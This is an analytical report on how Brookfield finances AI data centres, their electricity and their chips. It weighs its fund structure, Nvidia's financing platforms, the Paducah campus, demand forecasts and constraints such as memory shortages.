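# Brookfield's financing of power and data centres, and what it means for the growth of AI compute

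## How Brookfield pays for AI data centres and their electricity

Brookfield is an investment group, founded in Canada, that manages more than $1 trillion for institutions and individuals around the world. It buys and builds power plants, property and other infrastructure. In the past few years it has also become one of the larger financiers of artificial intelligence, paying for data centres, the electricity they use and, increasingly, the chips inside them. This spending is meant to increase AI compute, the processing capacity available to train and run AI models. That capacity depends on how many specialised chips there are, how fast they work and how much of the time they are in use.

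### What the money buys

An AI data centre, which Brookfield and the chip designer Nvidia call an "AI factory", starts as a piece of land with some prospect of getting electricity. The site then needs a building, a grid connection or a power plant (sometimes both), cooling equipment, and racks of chips. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Fast networking connects thousands of them.

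A rack of AI chips can draw more than 120 kilowatts, compared with 10 to 15 for a standard rack, according to Brookfield's *Building the Backbone of AI* (2025), a white paper for investors. Racks that draw this much power need liquid cooling, which adds about $1 million per megawatt to construction costs. The chips and the hardware around them account for up to half the capital cost of a new AI data centre. They also become outdated faster than the rest of the site, because a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months.

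The grid connection is usually the slowest part of a project. In the United States, the wait for permission and equipment to connect a large site or power plant, known as the interconnection queue, averages six years by Brookfield's count, far longer than construction. This delay explains the interest in behind-the-meter power, which is electricity generated and used on site without passing through the public grid.

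The industry measures AI data centres in gigawatts (GW), meaning the power a site can draw at one moment. One gigawatt is a thousand megawatts (MW). At 120 kilowatts a rack, that would feed about 8,300 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, or some 600,000 GPUs at 72 to a rack, though the real number is lower because cooling uses some of the power. Gigawatts are also a loose guide to AI compute, since newer chips do far more with the same electricity. By Nvidia's own figures, which Brookfield reproduces, Hopper chips use about 10 joules to produce one token (a fragment of a word) from a large language model, and the next generation, Blackwell, uses 0.4. Brookfield put the world's AI data centres at about 7 GW at the end of 2024 and forecast 82 GW by 2034.

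AI chips are used to train models on data and then to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. A big training run needs tens of thousands of GPUs in one place, because delays of microseconds between them slow the whole job. Inference consists of many separate requests, so operators can spread it over several sites, including some near users. In 2025, Brookfield forecast that inference would make up about three quarters of demand for AI compute by 2030. Sikander Rashid, its head of AI infrastructure, later told Walker (2026), in *Brookfield's vision for the 'backbone of AI'*, that he expected inference to take 80% of newly built capacity within a year or two.

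### Two companies called Brookfield

Two listed companies share the Brookfield name. Brookfield Corporation, led by Bruce Flatt, is the parent. It invests its own capital and is merging with the group's insurance business. Shareholders approved the merger in July 2026 (Flatt, *Q2 2026 Letter to Shareholders*, 2026). The parent also owns most of Brookfield Asset Management (Dhaliwal, *Brookfield's profits soar nearly 500% under Carney gov*, 2026), which is led by Connor Teskey. Brookfield Asset Management runs the funds and charges clients fees to manage their money.

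The split affects who carries the risk. If a fund's data centre loses money, the clients in that fund bear the loss, along with Brookfield Corporation to the extent that it invested beside them, and the manager loses fees. The manager also has reason to favour very large deals. Asked in August 2026 how the AI boom would raise its fees, Teskey told analysts that AI investments contribute to its property, credit, infrastructure and energy funds as well as the dedicated AI fund, and that the chance to co-invest in big deals draws large clients into other Brookfield funds (Brookfield Asset Management, *Q2 2026 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript*, 2026). Brookfield's AI investment is therefore much broader than its AI fund, and the totals for the two are not interchangeable.

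Brookfield already owned much of what an AI data centre needs. Its data-centre companies include Compass in North America, Data4 in Europe and DCI in the Asia-Pacific region, and Rashid valued all its digital infrastructure at about $85 billion. It also has a fleet of hydroelectric plants and develops about 10 GW of wind and solar a year. The 10 GW is rated output, which wind and solar plants reach only part of the time, whereas a data centre draws power around the clock.

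Brookfield also controls Westinghouse, whose technology is in more than half of the world's working nuclear reactors. Rashid cites Westinghouse as a reason Brookfield can bring its own power to a site. This seems to overstate how much Westinghouse can help in the near term, because it designs, fuels and services reactors, and large new ones take years to build.

Brookfield also holds Radiant, a GPU cloud company that rents out computing time on chips and has acquired Ori, a British firm in the same business. The owner of a GPU cloud has to buy the chips and bear the risk of their ageing, which a landlord leasing an empty data hall to Microsoft would leave to Microsoft. In return, the owner can share in a rental market that Brookfield's white paper projects will grow from about $30 billion in 2025 to more than $250 billion in 2034. The paper puts Amazon's return on renting out AI compute at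 25 to 30%, before any borrowing.

### From $10 billion to $100 billion

In November 2025 Brookfield Asset Management launched the Brookfield AI Infrastructure Fund as the centre of what it called a $100 billion programme. That figure is the value of the assets the programme might eventually buy. The fund itself is $10 billion, and the other $90 billion has to come from elsewhere.

The fund first raises equity from investors, who promise to pay when the manager calls for the money. The target is $10 billion, and Brookfield had secured half of that, according to Brookfield Asset Management's *Fundraised a Record $35 Billion in the Fourth Quarter*. The first investors included Brookfield itself, Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority (Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund), each for an undisclosed amount. Connect CRE, a property news site, wrote that the fund had "received" $5 billion, but Brookfield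 describes the sum as commitments, which can go uncalled for years.

The next source of money is co-investment. When a deal is too big for the fund alone, large clients put extra money directly into that project. The project then borrows through what Brookfield calls asset-level financing. The company that owns a particular data centre or set of chips takes out the loan, and lenders rely on that company's income for repayment. If co-investors added $20 billion to the fund's $10 billion, lenders would have to supply $70 billion to reach the full $100 billion. That split is only an illustration, but any plausible split would include a great deal of debt.

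When Brookfield Asset Management launched the fund, it listed four kinds of investment: AI data centres, behind-the-meter power, compute infrastructure (chips and the systems around them), and a looser category of adjacent businesses and partnerships. Rashid has since told analysts that more than half of the fund's scope lies outside data centres, in areas with fewer rival bidders. Brookfield's older funds make related investments. The main infrastructure fund often buys data-centre companies that are already operating, and the energy transition fund develops renewable power for many kinds of customers.

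### Borrowing against a contract

Lenders will finance most of the cost of a data centre, even though its chips age quickly, if a reliable customer has already agreed to pay for it. The customer usually signs a take-or-pay contract, which means it pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. Brookfield's white paper describes take-or-pay contracts of four or five years for GPUs, while Teskey spoke of 20 or 25 years for power plants. A project often can't borrow and start building until its first large customer, the anchor tenant, has signed.

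An invented example shows the mechanism. A company buys $1 billion of chips and signs a customer for five years, at $260 million a year after running costs. A lender charges 7% interest and wants the income to exceed the yearly repayments by a fifth. The largest possible loan is then

L = (C / k) × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

where C is the yearly income, k the safety margin (here 1.2), r the interest rate and n the number of years. It comes to about $890 million, so the owners need to find only $110 million or so. After repayments they keep $43 million a year, a return of about 27% a year. Had they paid for everything in cash, they would have earned about 9%.

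Without the contract, the same $260 million is only expected income. A lender might then want it to be twice the repayments, which shrinks the loan to about $530 million. A customer with weak credit also shrinks the loan, by raising both r and k. The length of the loan matters even more. Over 20 years, the same yearly income would support a loan about two and a half times as large, which is why power plants and buildings are easier to borrow against than chips.

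The owners' margin in this example is thin. If the customer's payments fall by more than a sixth, the owners get nothing and the lender is not paid in full. In project finance, the owners, here the fund's investors and the co-investors, ordinarily take losses before the lenders do, though the exact terms depend on each deal's contracts.

Teskey's answer to this danger is to be selective. "We don't build on spec," he told analysts, adding that Brookfield expects to recover its capital and earn its return within the first contract, without counting on a renewal or on the asset's value afterwards. If Brookfield holds to that, it has largely dealt with the risk that chips go out of date, because the customer will have paid for them by then. The customer could still stop paying. The owner could then rent the chips to someone else, but a large AI customer is most likely to fail when demand for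 AI compute is weak, which would make a replacement harder to find.

### Nvidia on both sides

Nvidia invests in the fund and is also the main supplier of what the fund will buy. According to the launch announcement, the fund's AI data centres would primarily follow an Nvidia reference design. In South Korea, Nvidia is likewise both a lead investor in Brookfield's compute venture and its technology partner.

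Nvidia expanded its relationship with Brookfield in August 2026, when it signed memorandums of understanding with Brookfield and five other financial firms (Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and KKR) to set up financing platforms that would raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. The $500 billion is a goal, since the final agreements had not yet been signed (Nvidia, 2026). In the arrangement described in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026), a separate vehicle raises money and buys Nvidia's chips, an AI company agrees to pay for using them, and the vehicle borrows against those payments, largely from insurers and retirement funds. Gillespie (2026) reported that the compute itself serves as collateral.

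The common objection to these arrangements is that they are circular. If a supplier gives its customers the money to buy its products, demand looks stronger than it is. The concern had some basis, because Nvidia had been backstopping purchases by customers, including OpenAI, for months, according to Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026). Nvidia responded in a post about the new platforms that the capital comes from independent institutions, each of which makes its own judgment about the customer, the demand and the future value of the chips. Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, agreed that this eases the concern, since outsiders would supply most of the money.

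The reply is a good account of where the money comes from, and it also applies to Brookfield's fund. Nvidia is one of several investors in the $10 billion fund, and if the programme ever reaches $100 billion, nearly all the money it spends on Nvidia's chips will come from sources other than Nvidia.

But Nvidia may share some of the risk by guaranteeing part of the chips' later value for some projects on the new platforms, with support for up to 25% of a deal. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, calls this "in a certain sense, a price cut". Unlike with an ordinary price cut, Nvidia pays only if used chips lose more value than lenders expected, and it would probably be selling fewer new chips then too. Thompson is more troubled that the loans come from insurers and pension funds, which hold savings that people expect to be safe.

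### What the fund had raised by late 2026

The fund held its first close, when a fund formally admits its first investors, at the end of June 2026. Rashid announced it on the August call without giving a sum. According to the same call, Brookfield raised $12.5 billion for infrastructure and energy in the quarter of the first close, and $11.1 billion of that went to three other strategies. If Brookfield counts the AI fund under that heading, the fund raised at most roughly $1.4 billion that quarter.

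Brookfield's infrastructure strategies drew about $50 billion of commitments over the past year, and AI infrastructure and infrastructure debt together added $10 billion, according to *Brookfield Asset Management Q3 FRE $864M (+15%), DE $763M (+15%)* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the company's third-quarter filing. If the $10 billion covers the same year, the AI fund had probably passed its initial $5 billion but not reached its target.

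The larger figures from that autumn cover the whole firm. Brookfield Asset Management raised $25 billion across all its strategies in the third quarter (Echikson, 2026, *Brookfield Asset Management Raises $25B in Q3*). A month after the company's September investor day, Balakrishnan (2026) reported in *Brookfield's new CEO flexes the firm's soft power* that Brookfield aimed to double the capital on which it earns fees by 2031, a goal that also covers every fund it runs.

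On the August call, Brookfield's executives said the firm had invested $21 billion across all its businesses in the second quarter, but they gave no separate figure for the AI fund. They spoke at more length about future investments, including up to $25 billion for Bloom Energy's fuel cells and a campus in Kentucky that might attract up to $100 billion. Much of that money would come from outside the fund.

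## The case that investors like Brookfield remove the main limits on AI compute

Brookfield's plans for fuel cells and the Kentucky campus follow from an argument in its August 2025 white paper. Brookfield argues that AI needs more compute as it improves and spreads, that compute needs physical sites, and that getting electricity to those sites takes longer than any other step. A firm that already owns land and power plants, and can raise the money for everything else, should therefore open AI data centres sooner than a company that has to rely on outside suppliers.

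### Why electricity might be the limit

The argument starts from scaling laws, the observation that models improve as developers train them with more compute and data. Brookfield cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Running trained models also takes more compute, because many now generate long intermediate text before they answer, and an AI agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one task.

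Faster chips can't supply all of that growth. By Brookfield's figures, a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and delivers two to three times as much compute, or 1.6 to 3 times a year. Developers have to get the remaining factor of about 1.3 to 3 from longer training runs, better use of the chips they have, or more chips, which generally need more power.

This is good support for Brookfield's view that physical capacity is becoming the binding constraint. But Brookfield also says that algorithms are not the constraint, and its own evidence undercuts that claim. The same white paper credits algorithmic improvements for letting the Chinese developer DeepSeek match GPT-4 at about 75% lower inference cost. A saving of that size lets the same chips do roughly four times as much work without a new site. It is safer to say that capacity limits what a company can do with its current algorithms.

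The six-year average wait in US interconnection queues is a better guide to how slowly new electricity supply arrives than to how long any particular data centre will wait for power. The figure comes from Enverus, an energy data company, and the wait approaches ten years in markets like California. In the United States, "interconnection queue" usually means power plants waiting to connect to the grid. Brookfield's *2026 Investment Outlook* uses the phrase that way when it puts the wait for new renewable projects at close to a decade. A data centre applies to its local utility for power, and may get it sooner if the utility has some to spare. Where utilities have none to spare, the two waits are much the same.

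Another argument is that Brookfield can shorten the wait. Connor Teskey writes in the outlook that the necessary power technologies already exist and that the difficulty is investing and building fast enough. In his August 2026 letter to Brookfield shareholders, Bruce Flatt writes that a data centre requires generation, transmission, land, financing and long-term customers, and that Brookfield has teams for all of them.

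This could plausibly save time because each party to a project waits for the others. A customer wants a firm date for power before signing, the power supplier wants a creditworthy buyer before ordering turbines, and the lender wants to see both contracts. A company that controls several of these pieces can move them forward together. Brookfield limits this advantage by refusing to build without a signed customer, so it can prepare a site early but has to wait for a tenant before spending most of the money.

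### From a gigawatt to a training run

Two short formulas connect a site's power to the compute it can supply:

N = P / p

C = N × s × u × t

N is the number of chips, P the power the site can draw, and p the power each chip needs, including its share of cooling and other equipment. C is the compute available for a training run, s the peak speed of a chip, u the share of that speed the operator achieves, and t the length of the run.

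A GB200 rack draws 1.67 kilowatts per GPU before cooling. The planned Kentucky campus would draw up to 1.8 GW to run a little over 1.2 GW of computing equipment, which suggests adding about half as much again for cooling and other overhead. That brings p to 2.5 kilowatts, so a 1 GW site can run 400,000 GPUs. This GPU count is cautious, since the 1.8 GW may include some headroom.

Assume a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, roughly what a Blackwell GPU can do in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Assume also that the operator achieves 40% of this, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and that the run lasts 100 days. Then

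C = 400,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this run would use more than 150 times as much.

Doubling the power of the site doubles C, but if training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, that covers only five or six months of growth. Better chips can matter more. For inference, the number of tokens produced per second is the power that reaches the computing equipment divided by the energy per token. By Nvidia's figures, the same site could produce about 1.7 billion tokens a second with Blackwell chips, compared with 67 million with the older Hopper chips. This 25-fold gain is best read as an upper limit, because it applies to one large model and is far above the two- to threefold gain per generation that Brookfield reports for compute in general. Even so, an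 operator with new chips at an old site may produce more than one with old chips at a new site.

### What a gigawatt costs

Brookfield's 2026 outlook estimates that a large data centre costs more than $10 million per megawatt, and that the chips and related hardware inside it cost up to $30 million per megawatt or more. With chips at $30 million per megawatt, a gigawatt costs at least $40 billion, so the programme around Brookfield's AI fund would pay for at most about 2.5 GW even if it reaches its full size of $100 billion. That is about 3% of the capacity Brookfield expected the world to add by 2034, so the programme would supply a small part of the growth in AI compute.

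Chips also make up three quarters of the total in these figures. Brookfield had put their share at up to half in the white paper only a few months earlier. The higher share matters to an infrastructure investor because it means most of the money goes into the part of the site that ages fastest.

Power equipment costs much less than the rest of an AI data centre. *Brookfield, Bloom Energy Expand AI Infrastructure Partnership to $25 Billion* (Proctor, 2026) reports that Brookfield and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy began their partnership in October 2025 with $5 billion. Brookfield's *Q3 2025 Letter to shareholders* (2025) gives the planned capacity as up to 1 GW. If $5 billion of fuel cells were added to a $40 billion site, power equipment would make up about a ninth of the total cost, excluding fuel. Doubling the price of the fuel cells would raise that total by only 11%.

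The most persuasive part of Brookfield's case is that a developer with a customer waiting can afford to pay well over the usual price to get power early, because the power equipment costs so little compared with the value of what it makes possible.

### Three ways to get the electricity

The quickest option is to generate power on site. Bloom's fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They run day and night and can supply a data centre that has no grid connection, though the site needs a gas supply. Flatt describes the technology as one of the fastest ways to get continuous power to market but doesn't say how many months it takes. In mid-2026 Brookfield raised the amount it might invest in Bloom projects to $25 billion, enough for about 5 GW at the price of the first deal. For comparison, Brookfield counted about 2.7 GW of off-grid data-centre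 projects that developers of all kinds had announced in the first part of 2025. The $25 billion is a ceiling on future projects, so we can infer little from it about how many fuel cells are running.

Long-term contracts for hydro, wind and solar power, which need no fuel, are more established. In May 2024 Brookfield and Microsoft announced an agreement for more than 10.5 GW of new renewable capacity in the United States and Europe, for delivery between 2026 and 2030. In July 2025 Brookfield agreed to supply Google with up to 3 GW of hydropower from American plants. Brookfield's contracts with the four largest buyers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) doubled in less than two years.

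The two agreements affect the electricity supply differently. Brookfield's hydro plants are already running, so Google can buy their output almost immediately, but the purchase alone adds no new electricity, and whoever used that output before has to find a replacement. The wind and solar plants for Microsoft do add electricity, but they have to go through the interconnection queue. If their output averages, say, 30% of their rated capacity, 10.5 GW of them would supply a little over 3 GW. Neither agreement shortens a data centre's own wait for a grid connection.

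New reactors could supply far more power, but much later. Brookfield and the US government announced an $80 billion partnership in 2025 to build plants with Westinghouse technology, and the government wants construction to start on ten reactors by 2030. Westinghouse's large reactor, the AP1000, produces about 1.1 GW, so ten of them would supply around 11 GW day and night. The Department of Energy has since committed $17.5 billion to finance equipment that takes a long time to make, and ordering it early should save some time. But a reactor started in 2030 will still not produce power until well into the 2030s, which is too late for the compute that AI companies want now.

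### The Kentucky campus

Brookfield's largest attempt to combine all this is near Paducah, Kentucky, on the site of a former government uranium-enrichment plant. The US Department of Energy asked for proposals in November 2025 and selected the partners in July 2026. Brookfield is to lease the land and build, finance and operate the data centre, while the power company NextEra is to build and own the electricity supply. According to the partners' joint press release, *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus*, the finished campus will have more than 1.2 GW of compute capacity, with up to 2 GW of gas-fired generation and 2.6 GW of batteries. If its racks use as much power as a GB200 rack, the campus could hold at least 720,000 GPUs.

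The first operations could start in 2028, only two years after the announcement. This would be stronger evidence for Brookfield's argument if the gas plants were also due by then. The partners' fact sheet (Paducah American Energy Hub, 2026) gives 2028 as the earliest date for the data centre and batteries, and 2032 for gas. Because batteries only store electricity, the campus would depend on existing power plants for up to four years, unless NextEra adds generation that the fact sheet leaves out. This is hard to reconcile with the partners' promise, in their joint release, that new supply will meet the data centre's needs as it grows. Arnold (2026), writing for Kentucky's electric cooperatives, also reported that generation would arrive in stages.

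Big Rivers, the local cooperative that would sell wholesale power to the campus, can't fill the gap alone. It has 1,114 MW of capacity, including what it buys under contract, and already serves more than 120,000 homes and businesses. The full campus could draw 1,800 MW, so either the data centre would have to start small or Big Rivers would have to buy a lot of electricity from elsewhere.

The partners plan to use the batteries to keep the campus from straining the grid when local demand peaks. If we assume the batteries hold four hours of output, they could run the entire campus for nearly six hours. The campus could then charge them overnight and draw on grid capacity that would otherwise sit idle, which is a sensible way to open before the new power plants do.

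Most of the speed, though, seems to come from the site. The enrichment plant used enormous amounts of electricity and left behind transmission lines that the partners say will let work start significantly sooner. Few other places have anything similar. NextEra looks no faster than anyone else when it has to build from scratch. Its gas plants would take about six years from the announcement, as long as the average queue that Brookfield presents as the problem. Two Kentucky utilities that asked regulators in February 2025 for permission to build two 645 MW gas plants expected to open them in 2030 and 2031, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Kentucky utilities request approval for 1.2GW natural gas and 400MW BESS*.

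#### What the $100 billion covers

The partners describe the campus as a $100 billion project but have not published a breakdown. At Brookfield's figure of $10 million per megawatt, buildings and cooling for the full 1.8 GW would cost $18 billion. POWER Magazine reported a combined cost of $2.8 billion for about 1.3 GW in the two utilities' proposal, which implies a little over $4 billion for the campus's 2 GW of gas plants. These rough estimates total about $22 billion before batteries, so the $100 billion almost certainly includes chips.

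One set of chips for 1.2 GW would cost about $36 billion and bring the total to $58 billion. The rest of the $100 billion may be future spending. *Paducah American Energy Hub*, NextEra Energy Resources' project page, gives the $100 billion as an estimate for the first 20 years, which is long enough to replace the chips several times. One replacement at the same price would bring the total to about $95 billion, still excluding batteries. If this is roughly right, the capacity that opens by 2032 will cost much less than $100 billion.

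It is also unclear how much of the money would be Brookfield's. Tenants could buy their own chips, and the partners say they expect to host leading American AI companies but name none in Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Flatt called the site "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure", which sounds like the worldwide programme Brookfield had announced the year before. Adding the two $100 billion figures together would probably count some money twice.

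#### What goes to the grid

The data centre that Brookfield and NextEra plan in Kentucky would leave 0.2 GW for the public grid when running at its maximum, because its gas plants would supply 2 GW and the campus would draw 1.8 GW. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the plants will connect to the grid and any excess will flow to the region. The excess would be larger whenever the data centre used less than its maximum, but the campus could need electricity from the grid when a large gas unit stopped for maintenance. In BNN Bloomberg's *Brookfield, NextEra plan US$100B data centre in Kentucky* (2026), Reuters reported that up to 1.8 GW could go to the grid, but the partners' release gives that figure as the supply for the campus. The partners also advertise "4.6 GW of dedicated generation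 resources", a total that counts the project's batteries as generation.

The partners still have to sign definitive agreements, and Kentucky's utility regulator has to approve the power contract. The partners expect to finish in 2032, a year later than the Department of Energy expects.

### Whether cheaper compute raises demand

Getting sites powered sooner is worthwhile for investors only if customers still want the capacity as AI becomes cheaper to run. Brookfield expects demand to grow as AI becomes more efficient, citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper steam power. Brookfield notes that OpenAI's price to developers fell 99% in 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, while the largest cloud companies kept increasing their capital spending,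 from about $270 billion in 2024 to a forecast $400 billion in 2025. That spending reflects what the companies expect to sell, so it is weaker evidence of demand than figures on actual use.

The argument depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose that demand Q varies with price P as

Q ∝ P^(−ε)

where ε, the elasticity, measures the strength of the response. Total spending is P × Q, so a lower price raises it only when ε is greater than 1.

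Brookfield's main example is electricity. By its account, over 70 years the real price fell about 65%, consumption rose about 15-fold and the market grew about fivefold. Populations and incomes also grew, and people acquired refrigerators and air conditioners. Brookfield attributes the rise in consumption to more users and more use per person. Attributing all of it to the lower price would imply an ε of ln 15 / ln (1/0.35), or about 2.6, an extraordinarily strong response. Brookfield also measures the price in the United States while describing the market as global. The example shows that demand for a cheap, widely useful product can grow for decades, but not how much of the growth came from the lower price.

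Like electricity, AI has many uses, and cheaper tokens have made some of them practical, such as agents that make dozens of model calls on one task. But AI prices have fallen much faster. Electricity prices fell about 1.5% a year over the period Brookfield uses, whereas OpenAI's have fallen roughly 95% a year. After a 99% price cut, customers have to use 100 times as much for spending to stay level. Chips are also becoming more efficient. In Nvidia's comparison of Hopper and Blackwell, the newer chips use a twenty-fifth of the energy per token, so they would need more electricity than the old ones did only if the world generated more than 25 times as many tokens. Usage could grow that fast in a young industry, but 70 years of electricity sales are little help in predicting whether it will.

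The comparison with power plants is weakest for chip owners. A power plant from the 1950s could sell into a growing market for decades, while a GPU soon has to compete with much more efficient chips. Total demand for AI compute could therefore rise as much as Brookfield expects while the rent on older chips collapses. Once its take-or-pay contracts ended, Brookfield would have to rent out its chips at prices low enough to compete with newer ones.

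## Doubts about demand, other shortages and overbuilding

The price Brookfield could charge for ageing chips depends on how much AI compute customers want by then and how much the rest of the industry has built. Brookfield's white paper forecasts 82 GW of AI data centres by 2034, but it also forecasts that total AI demand will pass 100 GW within ten years. Brookfield doesn't explain the difference, which could reflect its general view that demand will exceed supply.

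Most of the newer forecasts count electricity use by data centres of every kind. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (International Energy Agency, April 2026) covers the world. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), written for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, cover the United States. The main source for AI alone is *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint paper by EPRI and Epoch AI whose national estimate S&P Global reported.

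| Publisher | Date | Region | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookfield | August 2025 | World | Capacity of AI data centres | 7 GW in 2024, 82 GW in 2034 |
| Brookfield | August 2025 | World | "Total AI demand" | Over 100 GW within ten years |
| EPRI with Epoch AI | August 2025 | US | Power demand of AI | 5 GW in 2025, over 50 GW by 2030 |
| EPRI | 2026 | US | Data centres' share of electricity use | 9–17% in 2030 |
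| IEA | April 2026 | World | Electricity use of all data centres | 485 TWh in 2025, 950 TWh in 2030 |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | US | Electricity use of all data centres | 192 TWh in 2024, 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521–843) |

### Reading the forecasts

Terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the electricity a data centre uses over a year. They are related to its capacity in gigawatts by

E = 8.76 × P × u

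where E is the yearly use in TWh, P the capacity in GW and u the average share of that capacity in use. Operators keep a good deal of capacity in reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. Smith and colleagues assume that u is 50%, so their 649 TWh corresponds to 148 GW of grid connections. If every site ran at full power all year, 74 GW would do.

Modest changes in assumptions change these forecasts a lot. Smith and colleagues start from expected shipments of equipment. Cutting AI chip shipments by 15% lowers their 2030 figure to 578 TWh, and retiring AI chips after four years instead of five lowers it to 590 TWh. If inference servers run at 30% of their maximum instead of 20%, and draw more power when idle, the figure rises to 782 TWh with the same number of servers. Shipments are also hard to predict. The market research firm IDC recently cut its forecast of 2030 chip shipments by as much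 as half but raised its revenue forecast, because buyers are moving to fewer, more powerful chips. EPRI instead works from lists of construction projects (Mytton, 2026, *AI data center energy in 2026*), and has to guess how many of them developers will finish.

The forecasters also disagree widely about the United States. Smith and colleagues expect data centres there to use 457 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that demand across the whole country will grow by a little over 420 TWh in five years. If both were right, there would be almost no growth left for homes, factories and electric cars, even allowing for the extra year in the first figure.

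The forecasts have been fairly accurate over short periods. Data centres' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, as the IEA had projected, and use at AI-focused sites grew 50%. Berkeley Lab now puts US use in 2024 at the low end of the range it published in December 2024, while EPRI has raised its range for 2030 by 60%. Brookfield expected about 15 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates about 30 GW, but it counts every AI chip sold, including those not yet installed, and multiplies their rated power by 2.5 to allow for other equipment.

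If anything, Brookfield's forecast looks low. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 15 GW in 2025 to 82 GW in 2034 would bring the world total to about 39 GW in 2030, less than EPRI and Epoch AI expect for the United States alone.

Announcements are a much poorer guide. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, had 0.3 GW working in April 2026 and more than 9 GW planned by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Six more American sites were under construction, so the gap reflects an early stage rather than a failure. The IEA found that only about a fifth of US projects planning to generate power from gas on site had begun clearing land or building. Finished sites also take years to fill, and their peak demand is typically well below the stated maximum, so EPRI treats announced capacity as a sign of what is in the pipeline, not as a near-term forecast. Brookfield's own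 pipeline calls for the same caution, because the total of more than $80 billion in Industrial Info Resources' *Brookfield Boosts Global Role in Batteries, Data Centers* combines active projects with proposed ones.

### Whether someone else would build it

Brookfield's money adds to AI compute only to the extent that others would not have financed the same capacity. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year. At that quarter's rate, they spend $10 billion, the target size of Brookfield's AI fund, in less than five days, and $100 billion in about six weeks. Some of this spending is not for AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, Brookfield's estimate that AI infrastructure will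 need $7 trillion over ten years has quickly become outdated, since these four companies would spend about that much even if their budgets never grew again.

Rival investors work on a similar or larger scale. BlackRock's AI Infrastructure Partnership, whose members include Microsoft and Nvidia, aims for $100 billion including debt, as Brookfield does. Apollo led a group of lenders, including Blackstone, that committed $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips for the AI developer Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Apollo, Blackstone and the chip supplier Broadcom describe that loan as the first deal on a platform meant to support more than 20 GW by 2028. Brookfield's $100 billion would pay for roughly 2.5 GW. Both plans are ambitions, and even committed money turns into equipment slowly. The lenders are to release the Anthropic loan in about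 16 stages, with some $24 billion paid out by summer 2027.

The hyperscalers' accounts offer Brookfield a better argument. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of the same four companies plus Oracle with the cash their businesses generate. Since 2023 the spending has grown about 70% a year and the cash about 23%. If these trends continue, spending will exceed cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle is already past that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. These dates are extrapolations, but the companies' finances already show strain. Amazon's free cash flow, what remains after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, as The Next Web (2026) reported. By June the five companies had raised $255 billion in 2026 by selling shares and bonds, more than twice their total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented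 cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

The largest companies need outside money, but they can raise it directly from the markets, probably at a lower cost than the return an infrastructure fund hopes to earn. Alphabet alone raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

Smaller companies have fewer financing options. The Information called capital the primary bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from the GPU rental companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Epoch AI, however, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because lenders supplied nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's chips and data centres under a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

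The terms of the chip loan partly reconcile the two views. Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the loan, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such promise, ranks behind the rest for repayment and pays 8.5%. A young company can borrow a great deal if a rich supplier agrees to cover some of the lenders' losses, but it pays more without that backing, which is when an investor like Brookfield has most to offer.

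Brookfield would reply that it brings sites and electricity as well as money. The strongest recent support for this comes from Microsoft, which cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because, Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A developer that finishes on time is clearly valuable to such a customer, but it mostly makes capacity available sooner, since Microsoft would otherwise have kept looking elsewhere.

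### What else is scarce

In Brookfield's white paper, Sikander Rashid says, "Energy is the bottleneck today." By the spring of 2026, energy was no longer the only bottleneck. The IEA reported a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The shortage had developed within six months, and the agency expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. IDC's analysts also told Smith and colleagues that the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon inside each GPU, limits the market.

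Memory affects both how many chips there are and how much work each one does. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the conversation so far from memory again. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that in long tasks, such as those of AI agents, the speed of this reading limits the chip more than its calculation speed does.

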